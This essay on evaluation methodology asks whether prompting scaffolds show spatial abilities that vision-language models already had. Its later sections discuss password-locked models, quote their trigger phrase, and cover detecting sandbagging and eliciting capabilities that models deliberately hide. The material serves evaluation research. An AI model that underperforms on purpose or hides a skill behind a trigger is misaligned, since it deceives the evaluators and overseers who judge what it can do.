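Rewording the question itself may matter less. Paraphrasing 6,175 questions in *OmniCoT* (2026), a benchmark of panoramic scenes, changed the scores of six models by only 0.3 to 1.5 points. These are net changes, though, so many individual answers could have changed in opposite directions. *PARC* (2025) also reports that the 22 VLMs it covers tolerate simple rephrasing better than changes that alter the expected answer, but all were sensitive to some changes in the text or the picture.

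### A matched control for each difference

Each control below removes one confound, or measures its effect.

| What else may differ | Matched control |
|---|---|
| Wording | Write several paraphrases of both prompts and average over them |
| Added facts | Give the same facts as an unstructured list |
| Length | Add filler text of the same length |
| Answer format | Use the same format in both prompts and count unreadable replies separately |
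| Option order | Shuffle the options, or rotate them through every position |
| Image count and numbering | Repeat existing views until the number and labels match |
| Compute | Allow the same number of tokens or model calls |
| Prompt selection | Choose the wording on separate questions |

**Wording.** Both the direct prompt and the scaffold need to be tested in several wordings, because a direct prompt that happens to be worded badly makes every scaffold look good. Two prompts that both ask for reasoning can have different effects. In *ActionLens* (2026), which tests whether models connect events with the right place and time, Qwen3.5-4B scored 60.4% with direct answers, 58.2% with step-by-step reasoning and 56.4% when told to plan first. The planning prompt cut Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on questions about interactions from 76.4% to 39.6%. Every reply contained a readable answer, so formatting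 failures cannot explain the drop.

For the jar question, the positions and camera directions in the ground-truth map could instead be given as plain sentences in random order. If the sentences helped as much as the map, the map's layout would not matter. A prompt listing only the objects' names would test whether naming them is enough, which MindCube's map-drawing prompts do not test.

Kocour, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured 3D Scene Representations Improve VLM Spatial Reasoning*, compared prompts for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 800 VSI-Bench questions. The model scored 68.6% from the video alone and 74.5% when it also had a list of objects with positions and sizes, which other software had estimated from the video. In a control with only the names from that list, it scored 65.9%, so the gain came from the positions and sizes.

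**Length.** Filler can itself change accuracy. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, Zhang found that filler placed in the same turn as the answer lowered accuracy by up to 9.3 points by shifting the models' preferences among the option letters. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), every type of filler raised accuracy on a variable-counting task, but none did on an arithmetic task. Because the effect varies, it is worth trying several kinds. One option, from *Intention Collapse* (2026), is to have the model write a stream of consciousness about the topic without solving the problem, then choose a letter.

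**Answer format.** Suppose one prompt produces readable answers to 90% of the questions, and half of those answers are right. Another produces readable answers to every question, and 47% are right. The first prompt scores lower, at 45%, even though its readable answers are more accurate. Reporting the share of readable answers beside the score reveals this. The tester can also compare the prompts on only the questions where both produced readable answers, though those questions may be easier than average.

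Testers can't assume that few replies will be unreadable, because the rate varies widely between models and tests. In *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, the scoring program found a valid option in 77.14% of the replies from Llama-4-Maverick and in more than 93% from every other open VLM. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a text-only Llama 3 model with three billion parameters gave unreadable answers to 5.2% of the questions on one test and 47.4% on another.

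**Option order.** *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) presents each set of four options in four rotated orders and averages the results. Its yes-or-no version asks two questions about each photograph, one whose correct answer is yes and one whose correct answer is no. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so a model that always answers yes scores zero.

**Image count and numbering.** As a control for MindCube's added views, the tester could show each original photograph twice. The jar question would then have eight images, numbered as in the version with one added view. The two questions could use identical text, and any difference in scores would come from what the new pictures show. Repetition can also change a score, as it did when Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same video twice.

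The baseline should get as many model calls or tokens as the scaffold. Testers should report both the token limit and the tokens used, because equal limits do not guarantee equal use. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash used less than half as many thinking tokens per question with the object list as without it.

Testing several wordings of a prompt and reporting the best score tends to overstate the gain. Suppose ten wordings of a scaffold are equally good, and their measured gains vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest-scoring wording will look about 2.3 points better than it is, on average. That is nearly as much as the whole gain from reasoning in MindCube, 2.7 points. Choosing the wording on one set of questions and measuring its gain on another removes this bias.

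Kocour and colleagues developed their method on VSI-Bench, then ran it unchanged on three other benchmarks. It added 8.1 points on MMSI-Bench and 5.2 on SPBench-MV, but the gain of 1.9 on MindCube-Tiny was not significant. Gemini 3.8 Flash already scored 92.4% there from the photographs alone, which leaves little room for a scaffold to help.

They also tried the map-drawing prompt from *Thinking in Space* on their 800 VSI-Bench questions, and it changed Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy by 0.0 points. The same prompt had earlier raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy by ten points on 50 questions of one type. The model and the mix of questions both differed, so the new result doesn't refute the old one, but it shows that the gain doesn't carry over reliably.

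### A map with the wrong contents

The most direct way to test whether a model uses a map is to make the map wrong. Swapping the names of two objects does this while keeping the prompt's words, coordinates, format and length the same. On the jar map, swapping the bed sheet and the clothes rack puts the rack to the left of the jar for the fourth camera. A model that relies on the map should then answer with the rack. If it still answers with the bed sheet, it probably used another source, such as the photographs. Counting the answers that switch to the option the false map implies helps, because accuracy can also fall if a conflict between the map and the photographs makes the answers more random.

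Kocour and colleagues introduced one error at a time into VSI-Bench's ground-truth object lists. They measured the effect on Gemini 3.8 Flash with 592 questions about specific objects.

| Change to the correct list | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|
| Remove the object in question | 17.7 |
| Move it by half a metre | 7.6 |
| Move it by one metre | 14.5 |
| Double its size | 23.9 |
| Add unrelated objects | 1.7 |
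| Remove the whole list | 26.2 |

Adding unrelated objects to the list lowered accuracy only slightly, while errors in the relevant entries lowered it a lot, so the model was clearly using the list's contents. When an error should shift the answer in a known direction, as doubling a box should for a size question, the answer shifted that way 66.4% of the time. Answers from the video alone differed in that direction only 21.5% of the time. For size questions, though, the list nearly states the answer, so following it is more a matter of reading than of spatial reasoning.

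Because models follow false information, the gap between a correct map and a scrambled one exaggerates how much the correct map helps. It adds the harm from the false map to the benefit of the true one. To measure the benefit alone, the tester also needs an empty map in the right format:

map − no map = (map − empty map) + (empty map − no map)

The first bracket is the effect of the content, and the second is the effect of the format and its accompanying instructions. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026) used this design to study what happens when one language model revises another's draft. On programming problems, a valid but empty draft raised accuracy by 25.9 points for one pair of models and 42.9 for the other, compared with solving afresh. A weaker model's real draft led to lower accuracy than the empty one. On multiple-choice science questions, the empty draft changed accuracy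 by at most 1.5 points. Format alone can therefore produce a large gain on one task and almost none on another.

*Form, Not Content?* (2026) pairs each condition with a similar placebo and accepts an effect only after measuring it again on fresh runs.

### Crossing the input with the output

A map and an instruction to reason are two separate changes. A two-by-two design tests every combination of them, and Wang and colleagues ran all four:

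| | Direct answer | Reasoning | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 37.81% | 40.48% | +2.67 |
| Ground-truth map | 32.00% | 41.43% | +9.43 |
| Gain from the map | −5.81 | +0.95 | +6.76 |

If the two effects added up, the model would score 37.81 + 2.67 − 5.81 = 34.67% with both. It scored 6.76 points more, or 71 questions. This difference is the interaction, the amount by which the effect of one change depends on the other. Here, reasoning helped much more when the model had a map.

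In the same comparison, the model gave 61 fewer correct answers with the map when it answered directly and ten more when it reasoned. Most of the interaction therefore comes from the map's harm to direct answers, and the map helped little when the model was already reasoning.

The interaction also comes almost entirely from the Among setting, which accounts for 67 of the 71 questions. Rotation accounts for eight and Around for minus four. On Around questions, reasoning added 32 correct answers without the map and 28 with it, so the effects of reasoning and the map were nearly additive there.

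The design works only if neighbouring cells differ in one respect, which is uncertain here because the map conditions may have lacked the photographs.

Adding a scrambled map and an empty map as extra rows would test whether the map's contents matter in the same experiment, but the number of conditions grows quickly. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) crosses three prompt features at three levels each, giving 27 conditions for each of its 164 problems.

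### Counting the answers that changed

When two prompts get the same questions, those that the model answers correctly both times, or wrongly both times, don't help to show which prompt is better. McNemar's test uses only the rest. If *b* is the number of questions newly right with the scaffold and *c* the number newly wrong, then

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

If the scaffold had no effect, each changed answer would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Values of *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 would then occur about 5% of the time.

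The largest gain in MindCube's main table, from the ground-truth map with reasoning, was a net 38 questions. The published totals give this difference, *b* − *c*, but not *b* + *c*, the number of answers that changed between right and wrong. If 300 changed, *z* is about 2.2, and if 500 did, it is about 1.7. The gain passes the usual test only if no more than about 375 changed. About 500 would have changed if success with one prompt were unrelated to success with the other, so the test result depends on how consistently the model answered across the two prompts.

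The evidence for the interaction of 71 questions is somewhat stronger. If the two gains from reasoning vary independently, *z* is about 2.9 or 2.2 under the same two assumptions.

When few answers change, it is safer to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which eight answers became right and one became wrong. The formula gives *z* = 2.3, which corresponds to a probability of about 2%, but the exact probability is about 4%.

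Some questions, such as VSI-Bench's distance estimates, give partial credit. To compare two prompts on these questions, the tester can use a method that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for comparing two models. The tester subtracts one prompt's score from the other's on each question, then calculates the standard error of the average difference. If the model samples tokens at random, averaging several replies to each question also reduces noise. In Miller's example, using four replies instead of one halves the variance.

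### Subtracting the gain with gray images

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester runs 1,000 questions with a direct prompt and a scaffold, first with the real images and then with gray ones:

| | Direct answer | Scaffold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 40% | 46% | +6 |
| Gray images | 33% | 37% | +4 |

With the real images, 160 answers are newly right and 100 newly wrong, so *z* = 60/√260, or 3.7. The gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, and its standard error is about √260/1,000, or 1.6 points.

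The gain was six points with the pictures and four without them, but the two-point difference is too uncertain to attribute to the pictures. If the two gains are independent and each has a standard error of about 1.6 points, the standard error of the difference is √(1.6² + 1.6²), or about 2.3 points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2.5 to +6.5 points, so the pictures may account for all of the gain or none of it. The tester would need about 10,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point difference.

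Every question has a result in all four conditions, so the tester doesn't have to assume that the real-image and gray-image gains are independent. The tester can subtract the gray-image gain from the real-image gain on each question and compute the standard error from these differences. The standard error will be smaller than 2.3 points if the scaffold tends to help on the same questions with and without the pictures.

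Subtracting the gain with gray images from the gain with real images could mislead even if both were measured exactly. Suppose the four-point gain with gray images comes from 40 questions that the model can answer from the scaffold's wording. With the real images, the model might already answer 20 of them correctly without the scaffold, so the wording would add only 20 correct answers. The other 40 of the 60 extra correct answers would then depend on the images, twice the 20 that subtraction gives.

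The error can also go the other way if the scaffold makes the model refuse more often when the image is gray. The gray-image gain will then be too small and the remainder too large. Scoring refusals separately would reveal this. A mismatched photograph, which Liao and colleagues used as a second control, is less likely to prompt refusals than a gray image.

Subtraction is less of a problem when a model scores no better than chance without the picture. In *Toward AI-Friendly Cartography* (2026), two models answered questions about shaded maps with no image, with a blank image, and with a blank image and shuffled options. They scored between 27.1% and 28.1%, and chance was about 27.8%. A tester should still run the scaffold without the map, because it can introduce clues that the original prompt lacked.

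### Questions from the same scene

The calculations so far treat each question as independent evidence, but MindCube's 21,154 questions cover only 976 groups of images, about 22 per group. If a scaffold helps the model understand one room, the model may answer several more questions about that room correctly.

The correction depends on the number of questions per scene, *m*, and the correlation between gains within a scene, *r*. If every scene has the same number of questions, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). If the 1,000 invented questions came from 50 rooms, with 20 questions each, and *r* were 0.1, the factor would be 1.7. The six-point gain would still pass the test, but *z* would fall from 3.7 to 2.2. On real reading tests, Miller found that allowing for shared passages could triple the standard error.

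The bootstrap handles groups of unequal size. Kocour and colleagues repeatedly drew scenes at random, with replacement, and recalculated the gain each time from all the questions in those scenes. They considered a gain significant if the middle 95% of these recalculated gains excluded zero.

Paraphrases of a question, or versions with its answer options rotated, should not be counted as independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions, keeping all versions of each one together. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for analysing language-model tests, includes routines for paired and grouped results.

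### Testing many scaffolds

Testing several scaffolds makes it more likely that at least one will show a gain by chance. If seven scaffolds have no effect and their tests are independent, the chance that at least one gain will be significant at the 5% level is 30%. MindCube's main table compares seven scaffolds with one direct-answer score. These comparisons are not independent because they share a baseline, but a chance gain is still more likely than it would be with one scaffold.

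Holm's procedure corrects for running several tests. The tester ranks the results by p-value, smallest first. With seven tests, the first must fall below 5%/7, the second below 5%/6, and so on, and the tester stops at the first failure. To pass the first threshold, MindCube's gain of 38 questions would need a *z* of at least about 2.7, which is possible only if no more than about 200 answers changed between right and wrong.

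Splitting the results by question type adds comparisons, since seven scaffolds in three settings make 21. Kocour and colleagues wrote down nine hypotheses, and how they would test each one, before their study of errors in object lists. An unpredicted pattern, such as MindCube's interaction being concentrated in the Among setting, needs a test on new scenes before anyone relies on it.

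## When a higher score shows an ability the model already had

Suppose that a scaffold's gain has passed every test in the previous section. The model's weights never changed and its score rose, so it is natural to conclude that the ability was there already. Those two facts are only the start of the argument, which needs five premises:

1. The weights are the same with and without the scaffold.
2. The scaffold raises the score, and neither chance nor a prompt confound explains the gain.
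3. The scaffold supplies neither the answer nor the step that the ability consists of.
4. The gain depends on the image.
5. The gain carries over to new scenes and to other wordings of the scaffold.

The first two premises establish very little by themselves. A frozen model computes a fixed function of its input, so if it answers a prompt correctly now, it would have answered the same prompt correctly at any earlier time. This is true even if the prompt gives the answer, for example by ending with "the answer is the bed sheet". The model therefore already had the ability to answer from the photographs and the scaffold together. The other premises connect this to the ability to answer from the photographs.

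The third premise is the hardest to apply. Unlike a map, which differs from scene to scene, a fixed instruction can't contain the answer to a particular question, but it may still provide the ability being tested. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) consider it reasonable to tell a language model to imitate a professional translator when the task is to translate single words from French to English. A prompt that includes a French–English dictionary effectively provides the ability, even though the dictionary is the same for every word. In a spatial test, general instructions for turning a map to match a camera's view could do the same.

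The fourth premise is needed because the ability in question is spatial reasoning from pictures. A gain that remains when the picture is replaced with a gray image may still reveal something latent, such as knowledge of how people arrange furniture, which the model can use without seeing the picture.

The fifth is based on the idea that an ability is a general pattern. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as stable performance across similar conditions. The paper treats a single failure as an observation rather than a diagnosis, because the failure may come from ambiguous wording, unstable output or a parsing error. A single success is likewise not enough to show that a model has an ability.

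### What it means to have an ability

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a distinction that Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics to machines. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. For example, babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, even if they know something about gravity. When psychologists showed babies puppet shows, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, so they apparently expected things to fall.

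Removing an obstacle can also help show that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers tried to teach American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the syntax, which made it more likely that he lacked the capacity for language, not just the right vocal tract.

Printing coordinates on a puzzle board resembles the puppet show if working out a cell's coordinates is incidental to the skill being tested. It is incidental when the skill is planning a route, but central when the skill is reading a board. Applying Firestone's account therefore requires first deciding which demands are superficial, and disagreements about spatial reasoning are often entirely about that decision.

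One of Firestone's own examples raises a second difficulty. Many image classifiers label a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant" because they rely on texture. When researchers trained such networks on pictures whose texture didn't indicate the object, the networks learned to use shape. Firestone concludes that the networks were capable of using shape but didn't need to until their environment required it. But training on different pictures produces different weights, so the result doesn't show that the original networks could use shape. It does show what networks of that kind can learn, which may be enough for his comparison of humans and machines.

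Greenblatt and colleagues offer a definition that fits frozen models better. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across inputs that represent the task. The model possesses the capability if at least one "reasonable" prompt leads it to exhibit that capability, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't effectively provide the capability. "Reasonable" is hard to apply to spatial scaffolds, because most of them give more help than a dictionary gives someone translating a text, but less than a professional translator would. One remedy is to specify which parts of the task the scaffold leaves to the model, and to credit the model with only those parts.

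In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose a conditional analysis: roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". This suits cases where the direct prompt never got the model to attempt the task. But it is hard to tell whether a model tried without looking at whether it succeeded. If trying just means receiving a prompt that works, the analysis again needs a rule for which prompts are reasonable.

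### Four hard cases

The ground-truth map of the jar scene meets the third premise for the claim that the model can turn a map into a view, but not for the larger claim that it can work out a layout from photographs. The fourth premise is the wrong test of map reading, because a correct map should also help when the images are gray.

A list of relevant objects can give away the answer, depending on who chose the objects. For example, a model might be shown a photograph of a cluttered office and asked what someone would bump into on the way from the door to the desk. The list "door, desk, stool" gives the answer away, because only someone who had solved the problem would know that the stool was relevant. A list of all forty objects in the office would spare the model from having to recognize them, but it would still have to work out which one was in the way. If the model wrote the list itself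 from the photograph, a higher score would be evidence of its own ability.

In the third case, a hint changes only how the model guesses. Telling the model that "no" is usually right can raise its score on a test where most answers are "no", but the hint normally wouldn't help on new questions with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers.

Shifting a model's guesses can occasionally uncover a real ability, though. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% when "yes" is correct and 60% when "no" is correct. It picks the likelier answer, so it says "yes" every time and scores 50% on a balanced test. If a hint lowers both probabilities by 35 points, to 55% and 25%, the model gets every question right. The hint contains no information about any picture, so the model must already have been distinguishing the two kinds of question. If it used the pictures to do so, replacing them with gray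 images would eliminate the gain.

The fourth case is a model that researchers have trained not to use a skill unless the prompt contains a password. If the password contains no information about the answers, a higher score with it must come from what the weights already support. Only that exact phrase works, so the gain doesn't carry over to other wordings. The model therefore has the skill even though it doesn't meet part of the fifth premise. Robustness to rewording is good evidence that a gain isn't a fluke of one prompt, but having an ability can't require it. Testing the same prompt on new scenes also guards against a fluke.

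### Skills locked behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues built models of this kind to test methods of elicitation. For coding problems, they trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained the password, and a much weaker one otherwise. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Many of the training prompts contained a false password, so that the model would respond only to the real one.

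The password lets testers prove that the skill is there, which they can't do with ordinary models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a 2025 paper on detecting deliberate underperformance, relied on this in an exercise where one team hid models' skills and another tried to find out which models had hidden skills. Each model with a hidden skill had to score at least ten percentage points higher with its password on at least one task, because otherwise the training might have destroyed the skill instead of hiding it.

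The 2024 experiments provide little evidence about prompting alone. Greenblatt and colleagues focused on fine-tuning, and report only that prompting with worked examples was sometimes not enough to recover the hidden ability on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They also say their models are poorly suited to testing prompts, because they made no special effort to build locks that would resist clever prompting. A prompt that opened such a lock might not recover a skill hidden in some other way.

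In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried two methods on four password-locked versions of Mistral, a language model. One method put five correctly answered questions in the prompt. The other, called prefilling, started the model's reply with words that committed it to stating the correct answer. Two of the four models had a stronger lock, because they were also trained to produce different internal activations when the password was missing.

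| Locked model | Five examples | Prefilled reply |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary lock | 57.84% | 57.03% |
| Instruction-tuned model, ordinary lock | 51.35% | 50.27% |
| Base model, stronger lock | 26.76% | 60.81% |
| Instruction-tuned model, stronger lock | 28.11% | 25.41% |

Guessing among four options would score 25%. Both methods opened the ordinary locks at least partly, but the comparison doesn't include scores with the password, so we can't tell how much of the skill stayed hidden. In the third row, the five examples alone scored close to guessing, and a tester who tried only them might have concluded that the model didn't know the answers. Prefilling the reply more than doubled the score. On the last model, neither method did much better than guessing.

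All of these are text questions. If researchers locked a spatial skill in a vision-language model, they could measure how often maps, marks and written reasoning bring out a skill they know the model has.

### Why a failed scaffold does not prove the ability absent

Under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, a single reasonable prompt that works shows that a model has a capability. To show that the model lacks it, a tester would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, including ones nobody has thought of. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, therefore treat the score from any test that works only through the input as a lower bound on the model's capability.

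They also recovered nearly all of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models by editing activations, without changing any weights. In the model they examined most closely, accuracy stayed at the locked level until the edit had moved the activations more than halfway towards their unlocked state, and then rose steeply. If prompts can act in a similar way, a scaffold that takes a model most of the way to using a skill could produce the same score as one that does nothing.

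A scaffold can also lower a model's score. Niyigaba and colleagues gave five examples to ordinary models that had been told to underperform on MMLU. The examples brought out knowledge in Qwen3-32B, raising its accuracy from 27.25% to 73.00%, but lowered Mistral-24B's accuracy from 24.25% to 15.58%. In MindCube, a ground-truth map also lowered the direct-answer score, but this is weak evidence about whether the model could have used a map in another form.

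Failures still count as evidence, and a simple formula shows how much. Let *p* be the tester's initial probability that the model has the ability, and *h* the chance that the scaffold would reveal it if it were there. If a model without the ability never shows a gain, then after one failure the probability that it has the ability is

*p*(1 − *h*) / (1 − *ph*)

With *p* at 50% and *h* at 60%, one failure lowers the probability to 29%, and three independent failures would lower it to 6%. But scaffolds that all depend on written coordinates may fail for the same reason, so three failures may be little more evidence than one. The value of *h* is also usually unknown. Locked models are useful partly because researchers can use them to estimate it, at least for skills hidden in that way.

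Firestone discusses a case with quite strong evidence that models lacked an ability. Nine image-classifying networks performed at or barely above chance when judging whether two simple shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. The pictures were simple and the task had only two possible answers, so blurry input or an awkward choice of labels could not explain the failure. Firestone concludes that the difference between people and the networks is probably deep, but grants that another test might still reveal the ability.

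Fine-tuning is another way to check whether a model already had an ability. In the 2024 experiments, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, though multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. If an ordinary model still fails after similar training, it is more likely to lack the ability, but success is harder to interpret because the training may have taught the skill.

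### Whether to report the best score

Some evaluators want to know the highest score a model can reach with any reasonable help. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* argues for testing at the upper limit of a model's abilities, because skilled or malicious users may draw out abilities that a simple query doesn't reveal. Its list of elicitation methods includes prompts that break a task into steps, as well as Python, internet access and groups of models that criticise one another. According to the institute, research has found improvements comparable to those from a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. An evaluation that left out such methods could badly underestimate the risk.

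The opposing view is that a heavily scaffolded score describes a system rather than the model. Greenblatt and colleagues note that tools can let a system built on a language model do things that prompting alone could not achieve. With V2W's 3D reconstruction, GPT-4.1-mini's score on MindCube-Tiny rose from 43.3% to 61.7%. Someone who plans to use the whole system needs the higher score, but it would mislead a researcher who wants to know whether the model can imagine another viewpoint, because the software does much of that work.

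The case for the best score also assumes that users will find the scaffold and be able to use it. That is plausible for V2W, which needs only the photographs and other models, but not for a ground-truth map, since someone who photographs an unfamiliar room has no annotations for it. The AI Security Institute itself points out that malicious users differ in technical skill, expertise and computing resources. A best score is therefore more useful with a description of who could achieve it.

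Official guidance doesn't settle, for every evaluation, whether a higher score shows an ability the model already had. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which draws on the work of members from nine countries and the European Union, defines elicitation as "unlocking or enhancing" a model's abilities after training. This definition covers both sides of the dispute, since only "unlocking" implies that the model already had the ability. The network warns that poor elicitation can lead evaluators to underestimate a model, and that the process can also overfit.

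The network advises evaluators to hold prompts and settings constant when testing whether a particular prompt works better for a model, but says they may need to adapt the prompt to the model when testing what it can do. It adds that elicitation doesn't always aim to find the most a model can do. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score, with a handful set aside for early exploration. Evaluators should also record every setting they tried, including those they discarded.

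The United States is preparing separate guidance. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST invited comments on a first draft until the end of March 2026. The international network refers evaluators to this draft for more detail and notes that it uses the term "performance optimisation" for elicitation. That term does not specify whether the model already had the ability.

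*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that regulators should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate. It also argues that many of these assumptions can't currently be justified well. The proposed requirement mainly concerns claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Researchers who claim that a model already had a spatial ability need to state instead what the scaffold supplied, where that came from and what the model still had to do.
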